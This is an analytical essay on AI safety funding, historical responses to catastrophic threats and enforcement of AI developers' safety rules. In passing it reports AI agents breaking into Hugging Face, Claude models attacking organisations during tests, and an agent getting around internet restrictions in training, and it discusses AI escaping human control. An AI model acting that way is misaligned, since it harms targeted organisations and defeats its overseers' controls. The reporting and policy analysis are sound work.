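The fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, and about $144 billion four days later at $87.64. Very little of this can become grants immediately. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, the founders may have to wait until November, and the Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable. Employees who put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement, can wait even longer to make grants.

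No one has reserved the money for AI safety either. Anthropic's other commitments include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimates that AI fortunes could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy for all causes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If 5% of $37 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient plans to spend on it in 2026.

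### How an inflow lowers marginal returns

An inflow of this size could use up the cheapest good projects. The Slovenian newspaper Delo reports that the marginal cost of saving a child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more in the coming years. Berger considers this good news. Donors buy mosquito nets before malaria vaccines, so saving another life costs more once the nets are paid for.

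Coefficient may already have lowered its standard. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a Coefficient blog post that puts the bar for global health and wellbeing grants at $1,000 of benefit per dollar, half the earlier figure. A funder that expects to spend much more should accept a lower return on its last dollar, but Coefficient could also have changed how it calculates benefits.

AI safety spending is limited partly by a shortage of grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 in the world. If they directed $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17–33 million on average. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, thinks a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, spending $5 billion a year would take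 between 50 and 167 grantmakers. Muehlhauser says that when one fewer grantmaker is hired, the money usually stays in an account for another year.

More staff won't help much if there are too few good projects. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, said that hiring problems had held back its spending, but that it had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Zvi found the 2025 round much more encouraging, but the two were looking at different kinds of work, since Zvi puts a high value on organisations that influence AI policy.

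Coefficient Giving is now paying people to create more projects. Its Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an AI safety idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. In global health, its *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes a temporary surge in giving, partly to build up new funds that could each spend $100 million or more of other donors' money. If these efforts work, the next dollar will do more good than the old curve implied. But Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, warned in November 2026 that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", and nobody will know the results for some years.

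Extra money can also damage what earlier money achieved. In *The Flood*, Leicht points out that only a handful of groups in Washington are ready to spend large sums on AI safety advocacy. He expects opponents to organise against those groups if new donors pour money into them, and says that conspicuous industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. He would rather donors built a wider range of organisations first.

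### Safety funding that depends on AI share prices

*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), written for an AI safety strategy meeting in October 2026, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. These are quick guesses, but a fall that large would hit many funders at once. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, so a safety group with four donors may still depend on one industry.

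Another commenter suggested that this may not matter, because safety funding would be much less useful after a crash. That is plausible if share prices fall because AI has stopped improving. But Anthropic's shares could also collapse because a rival with better models took its customers. The danger would then remain, while much of the money to reduce it would be gone. Donors could protect against this by selling shares soon after the restrictions on selling end and holding the cash.

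Stan raises a related worry about independence. OpenAI brought in two outside groups after its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. One of them, Redwood Research, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. He and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 so that any large return would go to charity, and to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

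The transfer means the couple won't profit personally, but their charitable budget still grows when Anthropic's value does. The effect is much larger for Anthropic's own fund, which loses about $8.5 billion for every $10 fall in the share price. A safety group that depends on such money could lose future income if a strict limit it recommends on AI development were adopted, though this doesn't show that any group has softened its findings. Donors have good reason to promise several years of funding in cash, so that a grantee's next budget doesn't depend on the share price.

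### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

Pandemic preparedness has had little money, and uncertainty about the danger can't explain why. In 2019, before COVID-19, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year.

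At $2 for everyone on Earth, pandemic preparation would cost about $16 billion a year. COVID-19 cost the world more than $10 trillion, enough to pay for over 600 years of such preparation. Better preparation wouldn't have prevented all of that loss, but preventing just 1% would have saved $100 billion, enough for six years. The panel was pricing a modest programme, whereas the biosecurity measures that Shulman and Thornley propose would cost about $90 per American per year.

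Since COVID-19, governments have funded only a fraction of the pandemic preparation that experts said they needed. At least eleven high-level panels since the 2009 flu pandemic have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out. One likely reason is that voters reward politicians for relief during a disaster but hardly notice when preparation prevents one. If so, better estimates of pandemic risk may do little to raise spending, and advocates may need to find measures that voters value in ordinary years too, such as cleaner air in schools.

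### General resilience or AI first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, but they think the case for spending more is strongest when it does not rely on claims about AI causing human extinction. They see AI as amplifying existing dangers. If AI helps someone make a virus, they think the remedy is mainly defences against viruses, and only partly, if at all, changes to the AI model.

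Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is even less prepared than public health. Security specialists rarely model failures that could bring down much of the internet, and insurers say the losses from such an event could exceed what they can pay. Narayanan was teaching students about this danger five years ago, before recent AI models made it worse. He and Kapoor also worry about slow damage, such as chatbots weakening journalism by taking readers away from news sites. They think warnings of extinction are often sincere but mistaken, and may lead to worse policy. This objection is close to the claim that such warnings distract from present harms.

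People who put AI first reply that general defences may be too slow or of the wrong kind. Muehlhauser says the pace of technological change is unprecedented and that society has so far built very little of the infrastructure it needs to respond. Tuna points to the hundreds of billions of dollars companies spend on making AI more capable, and to the competition that pushes them to move quickly. Stronger defences also might not stop an AI system that was better than people at getting around them.

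The disagreement depends largely on how likely it is that AI systems can escape human control and get past ordinary defences. Suppose $10 million of clean-air equipment would save 100 lives in expectation, while the same sum spent on research into controlling advanced AI would save 1,000 if AI systems can do this and none if they can't. The research is the better choice only if the chance that they can is above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor would put that chance lower, and Muehlhauser presumably higher.

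The two sides would still fund some of the same things. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient asked for work on protective equipment and clean air, which help against a virus whether or not anyone used AI to design it. Resilience also has a practical advantage, because a funder can test an air filter today, but nobody can yet test a method of control on a superintelligence.

### Why money can't easily reach independent groups in China

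Independent AI safety work in China has almost no money. According to ChinaTalk, this is a bigger obstacle than any lack of concern about AI. ChinaTalk estimates that one or two of China's hundreds of billionaires could finance a sizable field of AI safety organisations.

Chinese law explains much of the shortage. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations in 2023, compared with 7% in the United States. Most of the money went to established causes such as health and education. Total giving was about $21 billion in China and $557 billion in the United States.

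A separate law, also from 2016, requires foreign donors to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. Public security authorities oversee this system. Many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home within a few years. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for AI safety.

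Suppose a foundation believes that $1 million for an independent laboratory in Beijing would reduce risk five times as much as $1 million for one in London. If it cannot lawfully pay the Beijing laboratory, it does not give up that larger reduction by funding London. It might do better than funding London, though, by paying for something the Chinese authorities would accept, such as joint research or talks between scientists.

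China does some safety work despite its lack of independent groups. Shanghai AI Lab, which has government backing, accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI. But it also builds AI models, so its total budget would greatly overstate what it spends on safety. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is a network of people who already work elsewhere. ChinaTalk's main concern is that a state-led system leaves little room for a young researcher to spend years on an idea that officials don't yet consider important.

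### Whether the grants reduced the danger

Grant records can show that a funder preferred AI to biosecurity, or that a field had no money, but not whether the spending made anyone safer. Redwood's work on the Hugging Face break-in is a fairly concrete result of philanthropic money. But to credit the grant with reducing risk, one would need to know whether OpenAI changed its controls because of Redwood's findings, and whether the other outside group would have found the same problems without Redwood.

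Policy grants are harder to judge. 80,000 Hours credits philanthropy with supporting the campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws in the United States. That campaign clearly affected policy, but it reduced the risk of catastrophe only if the laws it protected make AI safer.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't settle the matter either. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a programme halves that chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely without the programme and 95% likely with it, so they would be only slight evidence that the money had worked.

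## Historical cases of forced and agreed responses to catastrophic threats

The absence of a catastrophe is poor evidence that safety spending worked, but detailed records show what some past responses cost and whom they hurt. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses the term "response risk" for the danger that a response to a catastrophic threat will itself do net harm. Climate scientists already assess this risk alongside the hazard. For example, governments might one day cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. If a nuclear war then stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive within a few years.

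Most of Cremer and Kemp's precedents concern political power. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The act allowed officials to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them and underpinned a surveillance system that outlasted the emergency. The threat of sudden nuclear war has been used to justify giving the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack, as well as secrecy that weakened democratic control of the armed forces. Cremer and Kemp call governments' tendency to answer disasters with emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when the executive had more emergency powers, after controlling for the disaster's size and severity.

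These precedents are good evidence that fear helps governments gain and keep power, but weaker evidence of net harm, which depends on what the measures prevented. The disaster study is correlational, and countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt builders. Cremer and Kemp also give an example of agreed restraint. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banning hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research at almost no cost, though armies may also have lost interest because the technique didn't work very well.

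### Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in the 1970s, and Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it began operating. Fields reports in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. The diplomatic consequences for Israel were minor. According to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), a reprint from the US National Security Archive, the UN Security Council condemned the raid, and Washington suspended deliveries of F-16s but resumed them within months.

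If Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor kept nuclear weapons from Saddam Hussein, it was one of the cheapest safety measures in history. Many American officials later believed it had, because Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts this, partly because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of how much plutonium it could produce varied widely. The most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, and Iraq may have needed more.

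| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of them. It thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough material for a single warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

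Evading inspection would have been hard. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and international inspectors were due to visit as often as every two weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times unnoticed. They would also have used so much extra fuel that France, the supplier, would have become suspicious and could have stopped deliveries. Iraq did keep inspectors out for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, but some French technicians stayed, and the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

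After the Israeli raid, Saddam freed Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jeremy Tamsett, who makes the best case for the raid, argues that it forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium instead, a harder route that it had not completed by 1991. Reiter replies that Osirak would never have supplied the plutonium, and that Iraqi scientists had other unsolved problems, such as the explosive lenses that set off a bomb.

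Later research using Iraqi sources supports part of each account. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also led Iraq to take a slower technical route. Ten years after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Saddam wanted a bomb more than two years before Israel's raid on Osirak. *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) quotes the transcript of a March 1979 meeting, found among the millions of Iraqi state records that American forces captured in 2003. Saddam proposed asking the Soviet Union for a single nuclear weapon to deter Israel from using its own while Arab armies fought a long conventional war. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, Brands and Palkki (2011) conclude from such records that his aims were largely offensive. So Israel had good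 reason to fear an Iraqi bomb, even if bombing Osirak was a poor way to prevent one.

It is less clear whether he had already ordered his own scientists to build a weapon. Reiter dates such an order to December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom several colleagues and weapons inspectors accused of exaggeration. Braut-Hegghammer's account, which rests on several new Iraqi sources, is more credible on this point.

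A military strike can delay a bomb and still make matters worse. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of building nuclear weapons, and if it does, it will have them for the last 12 of the next 15 years. The expected time with a bomb is then 2.4 years. If a strike delays the programme by three years but makes the government more determined, raising the chance to 40%, the expected time rises to 3.6 years. The strike reduces the expected time only if the new chance is below about 27%.

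### The 2003 invasion of Iraq

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the claim that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that he had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some old munitions, but concluded that he hoped to resume weapons work once UN sanctions ended.

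Most of the people killed in the war were Iraqis. Iraq Body Count has documented roughly 200,000 civilian deaths from violence since the invasion. About 4,500 American soldiers also died in Iraq. Neta Crawford's *Blood and Treasure* (2023), written for Brown University's Costs of War project, puts all deaths from the fighting in Iraq and Syria at 550,000 to 580,000. It estimates American spending on both countries at about $1.8 trillion, excluding most of the future cost of caring for veterans.

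Even if all deaths count equally, 200,000 deaths match the expected toll of a 20% chance of an attack that kills a million people. If each death caused by the war counts twice, the war would have had to remove a 40% chance of such an attack. Without a weapons programme, Iraq posed nothing like that danger. Defenders of the invasion can say that leaders must act on what they know at the time. But inspectors were already at work in Iraq, and less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. A few more months of inspections would have cost very little compared with the war. Defenders can also say that Libya gave up its own weapons programmes nine months after the invasion, but Libya had been negotiating for years to escape sanctions.

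The invasion of Iraq is also a problem for Cremer and Kemp's proposal to let ordinary citizens judge drastic measures. Congress authorised the war, and most Americans supported it when it began. Cremer and Kemp could answer that they want careful deliberation among diverse citizens, not a vote in a frightened country. But the people most likely to die were Iraqis, and an American assembly would have excluded them however carefully it deliberated.

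### The 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign in June 2025. Iran had enriched some of its uranium to 60%, close to the level a bomb requires. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iranian authorities counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iran's missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

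The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also ended most outside knowledge of its programme. IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they can no longer verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. They also don't know where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are. Iran declared the Isfahan plant to the agency in 2025 but has never let inspectors in. On 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

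Some evidence suggests the damage has lasted. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites. But Iraq's experience after Osirak suggests a government may do its most important work elsewhere. American and Israeli forces also struck nuclear sites again in a second war that began on 28 February 2026, so the lack of rebuilding can't be attributed to the first campaign alone.

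President Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme, yet he justified the second war as necessary to stop Iran from building a bomb. If that was its real purpose, his government evidently thought the first campaign had not removed the danger. Iran now says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and its other conditions are met. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. If other governments draw the same conclusion, the strikes may make them less willing to accept inspection too.

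Nobody can yet give a credible figure for how much the strikes changed the chance that Iran will build a nuclear weapon. The strikes lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich large amounts of new uranium. But they may also have strengthened its leaders' desire for a weapon, and foreign governments are now less likely to notice an attempt to build one.

### Smallpox eradication and its forced vaccinations

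Smallpox killed about two million people in 1967, when the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated everyone around each one, so they didn't need to reach the whole population. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million. The affected countries paid roughly two thirds, and foreign donors paid the rest.

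If the campaign had prevented only one year of smallpox deaths at the 1967 rate, it would have cost $150 for each life saved. Eradication has lasted for almost half a century, so the true figure is much lower, although ordinary vaccination programmes would have prevented many of those deaths without a global campaign. The response also did some direct harm. The vaccine killed about one in a million people who received it for the first time, and in 1978 a woman in Birmingham died after smallpox escaped from a British laboratory.

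Most people accepted the smallpox vaccine willingly, but some did not. *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (Greenough, 1995) describes how foreign and local health workers in India and Bangladesh sometimes vaccinated people by force. In one Indian village, a team broke into a tribal leader's home at night, held him down and vaccinated him and his family.

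These raids came near the end of the programme, when a single infected household might have restarted an epidemic, and eradication fails if the virus survives anywhere. That is a serious argument for them, but it doesn't show that force was necessary, since isolating the household or spending another week on persuasion might have worked. Coercion also accounted for only a small share of the vaccinations, so the programme's success is poor evidence for it. Greenough warns that forced vaccination leaves resentment, which can make people resist the next campaign.

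### Securing Soviet nuclear weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Guards and scientists were going unpaid, and American officials feared that someone would steal or sell a weapon. Congress responded with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which paid to dismantle missiles, guard warheads and find civilian work for weapons scientists. In its first two decades, the programme usually cost between $300 million and $500 million a year. The United States spent $1.8 trillion on the war in Iraq, enough to fund the programme for 4,500 years at $400 million a year.

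The programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up all their nuclear weapons by the end of 1996. In 1994, American teams removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a poorly protected warehouse in Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's agreement. Some of the dismantling would have happened anyway, because an arms control treaty required it. The effect on theft is harder to estimate. No terrorist has exploded a stolen Soviet weapon, but nobody knows how likely that would have been without the programme.

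American taxpayers paid for this response, which killed nobody directly but may have left Ukraine less secure. Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons partly in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Some Ukrainians think the weapons would have deterred Russia, though others doubt it because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. The programme was also fragile because it depended on Russia's consent. Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013, and the United States could not continue the work there without it.

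### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined voluntary agreement with the threat of trade restrictions. Chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to phase the chemicals out, and rich countries set up a fund that has since paid developing countries more than $3 billion towards the cost of switching. The treaty also bars its members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside, so a country that refused to join could lose both its suppliers and its customers.

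Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022, the ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 state by around 2040. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Manufacturers and their customers bore much of the cost, which was lower than many had feared because companies found substitutes quickly. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, an example of response risk that governments addressed with an amendment in 2016.

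The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were essential, because without them factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The fund and the cheap substitutes also gave countries reasons to join. Because all three came at about the same time, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The threat of trade restrictions worked at little cost because governments hardly ever had to impose them.

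### How often economic sanctions succeed

Sanctions are a common alternative to war, and estimates of their success range from about one case in twenty to one in three. In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) examined 204 cases from the First World War onwards. They gave each case up to four points for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and up to four for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success, so a partial success to which sanctions contributed substantially qualifies. By this standard, 34% of cases succeeded. The rate was about 50% when the goal was modest, such as freeing a prisoner, and about 20% when it was to stop a military campaign.

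Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) used a stricter definition of success. The target had to concede a significant part of what the other side demanded, and nothing else could better explain the concession. Pape re-examined the 40 successes among 115 cases in the previous edition and accepted only five, which lowered the success rate from 35% to about 4%. He thought military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

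Iraq is hard to classify. UN sanctions failed to remove Saddam or make him cooperate fully with inspectors, but sanctions and inspections were an important reason he had no nuclear programme in 2003. A funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe should care more about that result than about whether he openly gave in.

Sanctions can also kill people. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), writing in *The Lancet Global Health*, estimate that unilateral sanctions are associated with about 564,000 deaths a year. Countries under sanctions often also have wars or bad governments, so the number of deaths that sanctions cause is uncertain. But a ranking that treats sanctions as harmless would be wrong, since most of the people who lose food or medicine had no part in the policy that provoked the sanctions.

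### Mandatory and voluntary measures in the COVID-19 pandemic

Comparing a country that had a lockdown with one that didn't is unreliable, because governments often closed businesses when infections were rising and people were already staying at home. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, made a better comparison using mobile phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses in the spring of 2020. They compared similar businesses in the same commuting area but on different sides of a county or state border, where customers faced much the same outbreak but sometimes different rules.

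Visits to businesses fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only about seven percentage points of that. Most people stayed away voluntarily, apparently from fear of infection, since visits fell further where more people nearby had died. The orders had a larger effect on where people went, shifting customers away from restaurants and other businesses that had to close and toward grocers and others that could stay open.

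If this is right, the orders caused less of the economic loss than many critics assume, and did less to keep people apart than many supporters assume. But the study measures visits rather than infections or deaths, and closing a crowded bar may prevent more infections than its share of visits implies. Voluntary caution also depends on people being afraid and able to stay at home. A disease that spread before it caused alarm might require orders much earlier, and a warehouse worker who can't afford to miss a shift may be safer under an order that comes with pay.

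### Why the record can't be read as a contest between force and agreement

Across these cases, agreement looks far better than force. Smallpox is gone, the ozone layer is recovering, and three countries gave up their nuclear weapons, whereas two of the three uses of preventive force may have made matters worse and the third was based on a false claim. But leaders tend to use force when they think nothing else will work, so it may have been used in the harder cases. Kazakhstan, for example, wanted help with its uranium, while Saddam wanted a bomb. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann finds that attacks on nuclear programmes are relatively rare, although governments have seriously considered a number of others.

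Historical success rates can be misleading when countries use force mainly in the hardest cases. Suppose 100 governments are seeking a dangerous weapon. Eighty would give it up in exchange for money and security, and negotiation succeeds with 90% of them. The other twenty are determined to have it. Negotiation would succeed with 10% of these, and air strikes with 30%. If other countries negotiate with the eighty and bomb the twenty, historians will record a 90% success rate for negotiation and 30% for force, even though force was three times as likely to succeed in the hard cases. The strikes might still be wrong because of the people they kill, but the success rates alone don't establish that.

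The historical record can also make force look more effective than it was. If a country bombs a weapons programme that would have failed anyway, no weapon appears and people credit the raid, which is roughly what Reiter thinks happened at Osirak. Successful threats are also hard to count. A government that gives in before anyone imposes sanctions may not appear in a list of sanctions cases, so the list includes too many governments that resist.

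Prevention is easiest to measure when the danger was already killing people every year. Smallpox deaths, for example, fell to zero. The effect of guarding a warehouse in Kazakhstan is harder to measure, because the warehouse looks the same whether or not a thief would have come. For nuclear programmes, the best substitute for a controlled comparison is often the government's records, which can show what its leaders intended before and after an attack. Historians got Iraq's records only because of an invasion more than twenty years after the Osirak raid, and Iran's remain closed.

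## Voluntary and enforced safety rules for AI developers

The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol probably helped keep countries in the treaty, although governments hardly ever used them. Many of AI developers' safety promises have no such threat behind them. The table lists the main kinds of rule from least to most compulsory.

| Rule | Example | Who agrees to it | Who pays | What happens on refusal |
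|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Anthropic's policy of February 2026 | The company | The company, and customers if a release is late | Bad publicity at most |
| Joint pledge | White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies and the president | The companies | No legal penalty |
| Disclosure law | New York's RAISE Act | State lawmakers | Developers, and the state for supervision | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
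| Mandatory audit | Illinois's SB 315 | State lawmakers | Mostly developers | The developer breaks state law |
| Duties backed by large fines | EU rules for general-purpose models | EU lawmakers | Developers, and taxpayers for supervision | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales, or restricted access to the market |
| Market ban | EU ban on AI "nudification" apps | EU lawmakers | Makers and users of the product | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide sales |

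Treaties that states would enforce by military action go further than a market ban. Only the companies consent to a rule near the top of the table. The people a dangerous model might kill have no say when a company adopts or drops a safety policy.

### Company policies and training pauses

Anthropic used to promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

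AI companies did pause some work later that year. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

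No AI safety law ordered these pauses, and they presumably cost a lot of money, so competition doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down. But each pause followed a failure that had already embarrassed the company, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. The pauses are therefore much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year because of a danger it had only predicted.

### Why a costly promise is hard to keep alone

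Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, each expect to make $10 billion in profit. If one pauses to improve its safeguards and the other carries on, $6 billion of profit moves to the one that carries on. Each company that carries on also exposes both of them to $4 billion in expected losses, because an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry. These are their payoffs in billions of dollars:

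| | Birch pauses | Birch carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Ash pauses | Ash 10, Birch 10 | Ash 0, Birch 12 |
| Ash carries on | Ash 12, Birch 0 | Ash 2, Birch 2 |

Ash is $2 billion better off carrying on whatever Birch does, because carrying on protects or gains $6 billion in profit and adds only $4 billion to its own expected losses. The same is true for Birch, so both carry on and end up with $2 billion each, when pausing together would have left them with $10 billion each. The payoffs also leave out harm to everyone else. If carrying on exposed the public to another $20 billion in expected losses, neither company would have a commercial reason to care unless somebody could make it pay.

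The result changes if Ash has a long lead. Suppose Birch could take only $1 billion from Ash during the pause. Pausing would then cost Ash $1 billion and save it $4 billion, so Ash would pause out of self-interest. This may explain why Anthropic's policy refers to a significant lead. But a promise with that condition would not apply when two companies are level, which is when each has the most to lose by pausing alone.

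Ash and Birch might also cooperate if they face the same choice every year. Ash could gain $2 billion by not pausing this year, but it would lose $8 billion in every later year if Birch then stopped pausing too. This prospect can sustain cooperation only if each company can see what the other is doing and one year of racing can't win a permanent lead. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. Evaluators inside both companies could help each trust the other.

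A law can change the payoffs directly. A fine for carrying on would deter Ash if its amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeded $2 billion. If Ash thought it had an even chance of escaping punishment, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to four layers of control:

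- Technical controls monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- A committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and that the companies will meet to set standards themselves.

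Competitors have at least made the same promise at the same time, which no single company's policy can achieve. But none of the four layers requires a company to pause, and a company that withdrew would face no fine. The accord may do more good through the written records it creates. If an auditor warns a board committee about a weakness and the company ignores it, the directors will find it hard to claim after an accident that they didn't know about it.

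### European powers over general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model is one that many different products can use, like the models behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025, EU law has required companies that supply such models in the EU to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Suppliers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce the dangers, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. European commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that they must also have outside experts test very capable models.

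The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the largest possible fine is therefore $1.5 billion. That is less than the $2 billion that Ash gains by carrying on, even if Ash were certain to pay it. Losing access to the European market could cost more.

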